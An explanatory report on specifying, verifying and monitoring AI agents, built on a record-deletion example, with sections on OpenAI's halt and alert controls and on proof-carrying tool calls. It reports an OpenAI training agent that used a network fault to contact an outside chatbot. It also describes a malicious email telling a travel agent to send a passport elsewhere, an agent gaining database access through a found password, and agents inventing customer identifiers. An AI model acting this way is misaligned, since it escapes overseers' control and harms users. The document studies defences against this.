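2. **Notice:** within 72 hours of an employee first recording evidence of such access, the developer sends the affected organisation a preliminary notice, even if the investigation is unfinished.
3. **Receipt:** the notice counts only when a named person acknowledges it. If nobody does so within four hours, the developer telephones the country's cyber security agency.
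4. **Escalation:** the affected organisation informs the national coordinator within 24 hours of reading the notice, whether or not it has confirmed the fault.

Each of these leaves timestamps that an auditor can compare. The third addresses the day and a half that OpenAI's email went unread. The drawback of the fourth is that officials will receive some reports that turn out to be wrong. The first is the most demanding, since OpenAI's search covered billions of training and evaluation runs, but it is the only one that shortens the longest delay.

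### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since published rules for its own staff and systems that come closer to this form. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages in a model's life: research, use by employees and release to customers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the central system itself goes down.

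Another rule covers the time before that decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time.

| Control | Checkable statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | From 35 seconds after an authorised person orders a halt, the job produces no model output | Halt every type of job at random times and record the longest delay |
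| Failure of the central system | If the central system fails, model output stops within a stated time | Switch it off during a test |
| Alerts | A run continues past the time limit only if a named person has cleared the alert | Raise test alerts, including at night |
| Staged review | No employee uses a model outside the isolated research systems before a review approves that version and its safeguards | Compare access logs with dated decisions |

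The halt is the easiest of these to measure, but it may not account for most of the delay. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. As 日本時事新聞 reports, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The job stopped two and a half hours after that. A 35-second halt shortens only the last step. A 30-minute limit starting at the alert would have stopped the job about two hours sooner.

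The statement about halts also covers only the model's output, so a company needs a second one about any processes the agent has already started.

For the staged review, it matters who can overrule whom. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. If the record shows only that a model "passed review", readers might not learn that leadership rejected the group's advice. The record should list the recommendation and the decision separately, with a name and date for each.

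Some of OpenAI's other statements are too loose to violate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a major training run, but describes the full standard as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will investigate and disclose cases of unintended behaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Any employee may propose that the company publish a case, according to 日本時事新聞, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when people disagree. This clearly gives employees a permission and the group a power. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it, and outsiders cannot penalise the company for withholding a case.

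### Who writes the specification

R protects only the records that the company still needs. A customer with a warranty claim may need a record that the company doesn't, and the other side in a lawsuit may need one that the company would prefer to lose. Legal holds exist largely for such lawsuits, yet a system could satisfy R even if it destroyed evidence against the company. A better R is that the company never permanently loses a record that it needs or has a duty to keep for somebody else.

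An omission like this supports the argument that writing a specification is a form of power, because the author decides whose losses count, who has to do the checking and what happens when nobody acts. A clerk applying an unfair rule might make an exception for a customer who complains, but code that enforces the same rule will not, and the customer may never learn that the rule exists.

If the author is a junior engineer who writes down what managers want, the power belongs to whoever can approve or change the document, so their names should be on it. A written specification restrains powerful people more than unwritten practice does, because others can compare their conduct with it, but this benefits only people who can read the specification and challenge it. Australian agencies had no part in writing the rules for OpenAI's research agents. PM&C also notes that developers have the best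 view of how their models behave, so a government that relies on their reports depends partly on what they choose to count as an incident.

Translators have some of this power too. If legal staff write "within a day", a programmer has to decide whether that means 24 hours or the end of the next working day. Language models increasingly do this translation, and they may change the meaning without anybody noticing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the correct meaning. This is one benchmark, and newer models may do better. Still, somebody who understands the original rule should work through a few concrete cases with the translator, such as a notice that arrives late on a Friday.

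The company can limit the author's power with little effort. Customer service or someone outside the company can write the independent second list of losses. If the author leaves out a loss on that list, the specification should record why. The people who have to meet a deadline should help set it, since they know how long the work takes, but they should not set it alone.

### E4 with names and numbers

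Two additions to S now carry part of what E4 used to assume. The code accepts approvals only from people in the approver role, and it deletes nothing on a day when legal staff have not given their confirmation. What remains of E4 is four smaller assumptions:

- **E4a:** whenever legal staff give the daily confirmation, they have placed on hold every record covered by a notice that reached the company more than 24 hours earlier.
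- **E4b:** whoever enters a hold also searches the records deleted in the past 30 days and asks the backup team to restore any that it covers.
- **E4c:** the backup team can restore any record within two days of a request, provided that the restoration finishes within 30 days of the deletion.
- **E4d:** a named person reads reports of missing records every working day and passes them to the backup team.

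E4a no longer requires legal staff to work quickly. If 60 notices arrive at once, they can withhold the confirmation until they have caught up, so the recall delays deletions instead of destroying evidence. The assumption fails if somebody confirms without checking, or if a notice reaches an employee who never forwards it.

E4b and E4c protect against some of those failures. If a hold reaches the system a week late, legal staff now find the deleted record when they enter the hold, and the backup team restores it two days later. If the agent deleted the record after the notice arrived, that is at most nine days after the deletion. The backup team can't restore a record if the request comes more than 28 days after the deletion. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia what it had recorded. If a notice went unforwarded for that long, a record deleted on the first day would be lost.

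E4c is the part most likely to look true on paper. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, reported that 82 percent of the government bodies it counted said they had a plan for responding to cyber incidents, and 71 percent rated their own backups at Maturity Level Two on the government's scale. The same audit examined two agencies directly, one of them Services Australia, and found that neither was well placed to recover its systems after a major breach, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The deletion company's backup team may be better prepared, but a written procedure for restoring records is poor evidence of that until somebody has restored a record with it.

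## Checking the widened specification

The deletion agent's specification has grown one repair at a time. Nobody has yet checked that R follows from S and the current versions of E1 to E4 together, and rules that make sense separately can fail in combination.

### One part at a time

An engineer can check one part of a system by replacing the rest with an assumption, and then check separately that the rest satisfies the assumption. Let ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ mean that whenever M runs in surroundings where A holds, P holds too. Let M₁ ‖ M₂ mean M₁ and M₂ running together. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) discusses the assume-guarantee rule, which in symbols is:

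⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩, ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ ⊢ ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩

If M₁ guarantees P wherever A holds, and M₂ guarantees A without assuming anything, together they guarantee P. Suppose they broke P in some run. A allows everything M₂ did in that run, so M₁ could also break P where A holds, which contradicts M₁'s guarantee. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a version of this rule for communicating programs.

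If P holds, a suitable A always exists, because a full description of M₂ can serve as A. Using that description saves no work, so the difficulty is finding an A that is much simpler than M₂ but still strong enough to prove P.

In the deletion example, let M₁ be the code that enforces S, M₂ the nightly program that sets flags, and P the property that the code never deletes a record under a legal hold. The code checks that a record has no order, claim or hold newer than its flag. A natural choice for A is that the program never flags a record already on hold. Any hold on a flagged record must then be newer than the flag, so the code will find it, and ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ is true.

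But ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ is false. The program flags customers who have bought nothing for seven years, without checking for holds. If legal staff place a hold on Monday afternoon and the program flags the record that night, the hold is older than the flag and the code may delete the record. Nobody noticed this earlier because E1 assumes that the company does not need a record when the program flags it.

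The company could change the program to skip records on hold, which would make A true. A safer option is for the code to prevent the deletion of any record with an active hold or an open claim, whatever the dates. P then no longer depends on the nightly program.

### Two promises that wait for each other

The rule requires M₂ to guarantee A unconditionally. It is tempting to relax this and let each part rely on the other. Suppose the agent has wrongly deleted a record that a lawsuit needs, and two teams describe their procedures as follows:

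- **Legal staff:** if the backup team eventually restores the record, we will eventually place it on hold. (The screen for entering holds accepts only records that are in the database.)
- **Backup team:** if legal staff eventually place the record on hold, we will eventually restore it. (We need a hold to authorise the work.)

With F for "eventually", the two promises are `F restored → F held` and `F held → F restored`. Both teams keep their promises if neither ever does anything, so the promises don't guarantee that the record will come back. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes this as a circular dependency between promises about the future, and a sound proof method has to exclude it.

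Other circular arguments are sound. Suppose the screen lists only real records as long as the code has deleted only listed ones so far, and the code deletes only listed records as long as the list has been right so far. Each part relies only on what the other did earlier. If both start correctly, neither can fail first, because each can fail only after the other has. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) applies this kind of reasoning to computer networks, attaching an explicit time to each assumption so that no chain of assumptions can loop back on itself.

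A promise that something will happen depends on somebody acting first. E4b and E4c already provide for this, since legal staff request the restoration when they enter the hold and the backup team responds. But the screen must then accept a hold on a record that is no longer in the database.

### Searching the combined model

Some faults appear only after a sequence of steps involving several parts. To find them, an engineer can describe every part as a state machine, combine the machines and let a model checker search for a state that violates R. The engineer can describe the language model as able to propose any record at any time, rather than describing its behaviour realistically. The result will then hold whatever the model proposes.

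Widening the specification multiplies the number of states to check. A record may be needed or not, flagged or not, and on hold or not. It may be in the database, only in a backup, or gone. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. Adding the age of the backup (0 to 30 days), the hours since a legal notice arrived (0 to 24) and the approver's decisions so far in the session (0 to 20) gives 24 × 31 × 25 × 21 = 390,600. A second record with its own backup and notice brings the total to about 7.3 billion. Not all of these states are reachable, but each extra record still multiplies the work of checking them.

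A modeller can considerably reduce the number of states to check. If the code treats every record by the same rules, one arbitrary record can stand for all of them. The 31 backup ages can be reduced to "restorable" and "too late", provided that the model can move from one to the other whenever the real system might. A one-record model cannot show problems of quantity, such as 60 legal notices arriving on the same morning.

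Suppose the model includes the nightly program's actual rule instead of E1. Even with the repair for holds, the search can find this sequence:

1. A customer with a lifetime guarantee has bought nothing for seven years. The program flags the record, the approver accepts the weekly plan and the code deletes the record.
2. A salesperson notices that the record is missing. The backup team restores it and clears the flag.
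3. That night the program flags it again, because the customer has still bought nothing.
4. The next plan includes it, the approver accepts the plan and the code deletes it again.
5. Nobody notices this time, and after 30 days the last copy is gone.

Everybody followed the procedure. The remedy is a "keep" mark on every restored record, which the code respects until a named person removes it.

Checking the language model's own plans in this way is much harder. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying and verifying language-model agents, and report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies showed model checking of long, realistic tasks.

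### Assumptions that cannot all be true

A proof of R is worthless if its assumptions conflict, and the deletion example already contains a conflict. One assumption about the agent's surroundings is that the record disappears from every copy on command. E4c says that the backup team can restore a deleted record for several weeks, which requires a copy. For any record r during those weeks:

deleted(r) → ¬copy(r)

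deleted(r) → copy(r)

Both can hold only if the agent never deletes anything. R then follows, since an agent that deletes nothing loses nothing, but so does the statement that every record the agent deletes is lost for ever.

If somebody adds the fact that the agent deleted a particular record yesterday, the specification contradicts itself and any claim follows from it. Let X be the statement that a copy exists, and let Q be any claim. Since X is true, "X or Q" is true. Since X is also false, Q must be true.

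Three tests can reveal such conflicts:

- Ask the model checker for any run that satisfies S and all the assumptions. If there is none, they contradict one another.
- Ask for runs that contain each important event, such as a deletion, a rejection, a late hold and a restoration. This is the test that exposes the pair above, because a run without deletions passes the previous one. Doshi and colleagues ran a similar check when they confirmed that their calendar agent could still do useful work.
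- Try to prove something absurd, such as that the agent never deletes a record. If the proof succeeds, at least one assumption is wrong.

When a test fails, the engineer can find out which assumptions conflict by removing them one at a time until the test passes. Here the engineer fixes the conflict by assuming that a deleted record disappears from the live database at once and from every backup after 30 days.

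### When to use probabilities

R requires that the company *never* permanently lose a record it needs. No search will confirm this while the model allows an approver to miss a wrong deletion and the mistake to go unnoticed for a month, so it is more useful to ask how often that happens.

Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each step and calculates how likely the system is to reach a given state, such as one in which a needed record is gone. It works well for failures that recur under fairly stable conditions and that somebody has counted, such as failed restorations or an approver's misses in normal work. It is poorly suited to other causes, such as software faults, which occur whenever their triggers do, and attackers, who choose the worst moment. A person's error rate may also change as the agent becomes more reliable.

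Modellers need not invent probabilities. In a Markov decision process, some steps have probabilities and others remain open choices, and the checker reports the worst result over all choices. For the deletion agent, the language model's proposals can stay open while the approver and the backups have measured rates. If a rate is unknown, the modeller can leave it as a parameter. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends assume-guarantee rules to such models, so engineers can check the parts separately over a range of parameter values.

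Few researchers have applied this to language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues classify only one of the 38 studies they cover as probabilistic. That study describes ProbGuard, which learns a model of an agent's behaviour from past runs and uses it to predict violations. In household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent while the agent still completed 80 percent of its tasks. In driving, it predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms.

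### How many records the company loses

For the deletion agent, simple multiplication gives a first estimate. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions a month.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed deletions a month | 1,000 | Invented |
| Wrong flags among them | 1% | Invented |
| Wrong deletions that approvers catch | 13.6% | Measured in Anthropic's experiment, on testers approving coding commands |
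| Wrongly deleted records restored from backup | 90% | Invented |

The agent proposes 10 wrong deletions, approvers let 8.64 of them through, and the company fails to restore a tenth of those:

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.90) ≈ 0.86

That is about ten permanently lost records a year. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | Records lost a month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
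| Approvers catch nothing | 1.00 |
| Approvers catch 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.1% of flags are wrong | 0.09 |
| 5% of flags are wrong | 4.32 |
| The company restores 50% | 4.32 |
| The company restores 99% | 0.09 |

If the company removed the approver altogether, it would lose about one more record every seven months. To lose fewer than one record a year, it would have to restore just over 99 percent of wrong deletions, or reduce wrong flags to slightly under one in a thousand.

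The calculation also assumes that the company restores 90 percent of the wrong deletions that approvers missed. Approvers are likely to miss a wrong deletion when nobody remembers the customer, and nobody is likely to notice afterwards that the record is gone. If the company restores only 70 percent of these records, the estimate triples to 2.6 records a month. The restoration rate therefore has to come from deletions that approvers have already let through. A test using the company's best-known customers would overestimate it.

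Failures can also be correlated between records. Suppose the backups fail completely in one month out of ten and work perfectly otherwise. The average loss is still 0.86 records a month, but the company loses nothing in nine months and about nine records in the tenth. If failures were independent, only about 42 percent of months would pass without a loss. A company that looked only at the average, or only at a few good months, would miss this difference.

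A single cause can also produce many wrong flags at once. Suppose the 480 records from last year's takeover all have the wrong date, and one plan includes them all. The approver either rejects the plan or approves all 480 deletions. If the approver approves them, the company can expect to lose 48 records at the usual restoration rate, and all 480 if the backups fail that month. The model should therefore include each shared cause, such as the bad import, as one event that affects many records.

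R as written is false whichever of these figures is used. The managers have to decide how many losses they will accept and of what size, and put those limits into R.

### Formulas with the wrong meaning

All these checks start from formulas that people or language models have translated from ordinary sentences. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct translation as a formula that is both sound and complete. Let ⟦η⟧ be the set of behaviours that the user intends by a sentence η, and ⟦ψ⟧ the set that the formula ψ allows. The formula is sound if it allows only intended behaviour, ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, and complete if it allows all intended behaviour, ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧.

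The first version of S was unsound because it allowed two deletions on one approval. The specification "Never delete anything" is sound but incomplete. No program can check whether S matches ⟦η⟧, because only the user knows ⟦η⟧.

The low rates of correct translation in Dantas and colleagues' review come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simple planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. A model reads a description of a puzzle and writes the problem in a formal planning language. A program then turns the translation and a reference answer into graphs and tests whether they describe the same problem. A planner could read 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's translations, and 94.4 percent had a solution, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. So a planner could have found valid plans for most of the wrong translations. The best model, a version of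 Gemma 2 with extra training on the task, translated 34.2 percent correctly.

Newer models do far better on these puzzles. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to two chances to repair their answers. GPT-5.5 kept the meaning in 93 to 98 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in all of them, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini managed 27 to 42 percent. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested models on translating the goals of video game testers, and every model was right more than 92 percent of the time.

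Rules about time and quantity appear to be harder to translate. Rosa and colleagues found that, on planning problems with such rules, GPT-5.5 reproduced the reference answer in 7 to 13 percent of cases and Opus 4.7 in 22 to 25 percent. This measure is stricter because translations that express the same problem in another way also count as failures, so the share that were wrong is unknown.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system that translates requirements into temporal logic, a notation that can express the 24-hour rule for legal holds. Of the system's formulas, 86 percent were satisfiable, meaning that some behaviour could meet them, but only 28 percent were equivalent to the reference. At least 58 percent would therefore have passed a test for contradictions while differing in meaning from the reference.

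Asking another language model to judge the translation is a weak safeguard. Rosa and colleagues judged 24 translations themselves, and their model's verdicts matched theirs on 13. A better check is to have two people or models translate the sentence independently and then try to prove the two formulas equivalent, as the agents did in the audit of CLEVER. This can still miss a misunderstanding that both translators share.

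### Blocking an action does not finish the task

Even a correct rule may only stop an agent, leaving its work undone. If this happened to the deletion agent, the company would keep old personal data too long, which is one of the losses it wants to avoid.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both outcomes. Agents built on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, changed flight bookings and shop orders for simulated customers, under rules such as checking a customer's identity first. In some runs, a verifier, which was a second copy of the same model, reviewed each proposed action and could send it back for revision. With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of the proposed actions that broke the rules. Yet in 11 of the 12 settings, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks without a violation, and in the other they completed 5.3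 percent.

| Model and task | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Completed safely, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The table does not show that enforcement reduces safe completion, although Dantas and colleagues list this study as evidence that it does. Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier. The study does show that agents can have a high rate of blocked actions and still complete almost no work safely. Agents with a verifier also used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as agents without one.

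In the shop, over 93 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's violations involved invented identifiers. When one customer was reluctant to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. Sah and colleagues recommend that ordinary code reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier lookup. Similarly, the deletion agent's code already accepts only record numbers from the approved list.

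No other team has replicated the study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of its result at their lowest level. Both models are much weaker than current leading ones, which may recover better after a refusal. Agent-C, another system in the review, steers the model towards a permitted action instead of only blocking the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. A specification should therefore measure safe completion as well as blocked actions, and state what the agent should do after a refusal.

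### A proof with every tool call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose requiring the agent to prove that each action is safe before taking it. The people involved first agree on a formal contract, which contains clauses that must hold at every moment and a model of what each tool can do. The agent then works as usual but must attach a proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can try again or do something else.

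For a tool call that starts in state s, the agent must prove that every state s′ the tool might produce satisfies the clauses C:

∀s′: D(s, s′) → C(s′)

D is the model of the tool. It has to cover the states during the call as well as at the end, and any changes that other people or programs might cause during the call. The agent cannot see everything, so its proof must hold for every state consistent with what it can see. The proof must also show that D allows at least one s′. Otherwise the formula would be vacuously true of any call that the model did not cover, just as R is vacuously true of an agent that deletes nothing.

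In one example of the Airlock, a travel agency's agent books a family's trip. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. It tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and it later receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address. The agent cannot prove that either action satisfies the clauses, so neither happens. The Airlock does not need to detect the bad motive or the malicious email. Nobody has to foresee every safe sequence of bookings either, because the agent can choose any sequence it can justify step by step.

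Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses always hold, whatever the agent requests, under four conditions. The checker must accept only valid proofs. The tool models must cover everything the tools can do. The contract must start in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the Airlock's own actions must keep it in such a state. The Airlock must also run as specified, so that it carries out the same call it checked. The team's implementation relies on Lean's checker, which accepted false proofs in 2026, but the method also allows several independent checkers.

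Even then, the theorem applies only to the Airlock's recorded state. For example, the ledger can stay within budget while the hotel charges an extra fee. The paper cites Jackson and Zave's work on the gap between the record and the world, and its fifth section states what else must be true for compliance to imply safety in the world. Let ρ(w, s) mean that the recorded state s correctly describes the world w.

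| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail for the deletion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | If ρ(w, s) holds when a call starts, the record stays correct throughout the call. It must also be correct when the contract starts. | A notice of a lawsuit is in somebody's inbox, and the database shows no hold |
| Adequacy | ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) → Safe(w): if a correct record satisfies the clauses, the world is safe | The clauses protect records the company needs but not those a customer needs |
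| Isolation | The agent can affect the world and the records only through the Airlock | The agent finds a password that gives it direct access to the database |

Fidelity and adequacy, together with the four earlier conditions, ensure that the world is safe from the start of the contract until it closes. Isolation extends this guarantee to every agent. It lets engineers establish fidelity and check the tool models once, with no agent running, and reuse the results for any agent. If agents are not isolated, the models might have to include everything an agent could do without using the tools. Isolation is not strictly necessary, because a contract can allow direct access if every possible effect of that access is harmless.

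There is a tradeoff between fidelity and adequacy. "The hotel confirmed the booking at three o'clock" remains true if the hotel cancels at four, whereas "the booking is confirmed" does not. Recording only the first statement makes fidelity easy to achieve, but it doesn't ensure that the family has a room. Similarly, the deletion code can always truthfully record that the database showed no hold when it checked, but that is enough for R only if the legal staff's confirmation was also right.

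The contract can also name an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. The record of the hotel's rating is then correct by definition, and whether the family will like the hotel becomes a question of adequacy. Once the definitions are fixed, simple arithmetic may be enough to prove adequacy. For example, the budget is safe if actual spending never exceeds recorded commitments and those commitments never exceed 2,000 euros. But the proof cannot show that the definition of "safe" matches what people want.

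Assume-guarantee reasoning applies again when a contract combines tools from different suppliers. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require each tool's description to include what can happen while the tool waits, and every other tool must stay within what that description allows.

The guarantee covers what must never happen while the contract is open. It does not ensure that the agent finishes its work, although a contract with a deadline will start to close by that deadline. The guarantee may also end too early. If the deletion agent's contract closes after the last deletion of the month, the backup program can still discard the only remaining copy of a needed record 30 days later. To prevent this, the contract would have to stay open for those 30 days or include a clause that stops the backup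 program from discarding a copy before somebody has checked it.

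## Testing the assumptions before and during use

An assumption in a specification can be wrong from the start or become wrong over time, as slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) point out. Tests before use can expose the first kind of error, but detecting the second requires monitoring during use.

The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, shows how assumptions can stop being true over time. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reports that the plant was losing money before the leak and that the company had ordered cuts. Staff ignored the rule against filling tanks more than half full. Somebody turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical at a safe temperature and raised the alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. An audit two years earlier had found many safety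 devices inoperable or inadequate, but Union Carbide never made sure they were fixed.

Leveson argues that decades of looking for warning signs that apply to every plant, such as a maintenance backlog, have achieved little. She proposes deriving the signs from the assumptions behind each system and giving managers a process for acting on them.

### The assumption register

An assumption register lists each assumption with its evidence, the person responsible for it, a sign that it has failed and the response to that sign. The deletion company's register might look like this, with invented evidence:

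| Assumption | Evidence | Person responsible | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E1:** the company does not need a record when the program flags it, and any later need reaches the database before the deletion | Of 1,000 flagged records, the company needed 10 | Manager of the customer database | Over 1% of a weekly sample is needed, or a clerk enters a claim after the deletion | Stop deleting records from that source and restore those affected |
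| **E2:** the list gives approvers enough information, and the screen displays it as the code produced it | Six approvers judged test records from the screen alone | Designer of the screen | Approvers look customers up elsewhere, or a column is cut off | Withdraw the screen until it is fixed |
| **E3:** approvers reject at least *p* percent of wrong deletions | None, so *p* is 0 | Approvers' manager | Once *p* is above 0, approvers catch fewer planted mistakes than it requires | Set *p* back to 0 and recalculate losses |
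| **E4a:** a daily confirmation means that every notice over 24 hours old has its holds | Three months of mail compared with the holds | Head of the legal department | An auditor finds an older notice without a hold | Stop deletions and search the past 30 days |
| **E4b:** whoever enters a hold searches recent deletions and requests any restorations | The last ten holds traced | Head of the legal department | A hold has no logged search | Run the search that day |
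| **E4c:** the backup team can restore any record within two days | 29 of 30 test restorations succeeded | Head of the backup team | A test fails or takes too long | Stop deletions until a test succeeds |
| **E4d:** somebody reads reports of missing records every working day | Ten test reports, all read in time | Head of customer service | A test report waits longer than a working day | Pass the job to a deputy |

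The second column shows that E1 and E4c are false as written, because the company needed ten of the flagged records and one restoration failed. The company has to fix the causes or replace "does not need" and "any" with rates, and then check what version of R the argument still supports.

A small sample can't establish a very low error rate. If *n* random checks find no mistakes, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To keep losses under one record a year, it needed either fewer than one wrong flag in a thousand or a restoration rate just above 99 percent. To show the first, it must check about 3,000 flagged records and find no mistakes. To show the second, it must successfully restore every record in a sample of at least 300 wrong deletions that approvers let through.

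Assumed rates should also be compared with experience in use. Leveson's example is the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, which were assumed to have one event in 10 million flight hours but had two in the first 52,000. At the assumed rate, the expected number by then was about 0.005, so even one event would have been strong evidence against the assumption.

### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately to see what happens. Fonseca and colleagues did this to the unverified code around verified programs. The deletion company can also plant faults in its data, mail and backups, using invented customers so that nobody loses a real record:

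- Give a record the wrong date and see whether the weekly sample finds it.
- Send a notice of a lawsuit to a salesperson late on a Friday and see whether legal staff withhold Monday's confirmation.
- Make a backup copy unreadable and then request the record.

Some tests should combine faults, because a permanent loss usually results from several. For example, a test could place a late hold on a record whose backup is unreadable. Each test should continue until the person named in the register has responded, because at Bhopal the audit found the faults but no response followed.

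For E3, the planted faults are wrong deletions mixed in with an approver's ordinary requests. If one request in 100 is wrong and a session contains 20, an approver sees one wrong deletion every five sessions on average, so collecting 50 takes about 250 sessions. Planting them more often would be quicker, but people probably catch a larger share of mistakes when mistakes are common, which would make the measured *p* too high. Even with 50 cases the estimate is rough, because if approvers catch seven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 percent.

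### Simulated customers

Trials with people are slow, so developers of agents that talk to customers often use a second language model to play the customer. The best-known benchmark of this type is τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline. The customer model receives private instructions with a goal, such as returning an order, and should reveal the details gradually. The agent uses tools to read and change a database, and must follow the company's rules. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

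*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer a simulated phone. If the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the model playing the customer has to use a tool that changes the phone's state. A program then checks the final state, for example whether the phone has service. Tying the customer to the phone made the simulation more reliable. The customer model had an error rate of 16 percent in these tasks, compared with 40 percent in the older shop tasks.

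The next version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, adds faults that occur in real calls. Callers interrupt, background noise covers their words and the connection drops parts of sentences. Voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent of tasks under clean conditions and 26 to 38 percent under realistic ones. A single misheard letter in a name or email address could stop the agent from identifying the customer, and every later step then failed.

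### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The simulators tended to give more information at once and complain less. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. When the researchers described these differences to one model and asked it to behave more like a person, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

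Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Some of the difference between the simulated and human results is to be expected, since five runs are too few to establish a task's difficulty.

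The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on simulated customers could therefore misjudge its service more badly for some groups of customers than for others.

The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. In 24.4 percent of successful conversations, the simulated customer broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked. This hardly changed the agent's success rate, but it saved the agent about one tool call per successful conversation, so part of the intended test never took place.

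Scoring the simulators is difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. None of the four existing scoring methods they tested detected more than six. Their own method detected all ten, though they had designed it with these faults in mind. They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and no simulator was best at all three of the tasks they measured: ranking agents, matching the overall behaviour of users and preserving each individual's goals.

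The people in the τ-bench studies were also playing roles, and customers spending real money may behave differently. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that τ-bench's simulated customer cannot give up its goal. The paper also compared simulators with real purchases and found that the simulators' distortion was concentrated among customers who eventually did not buy.

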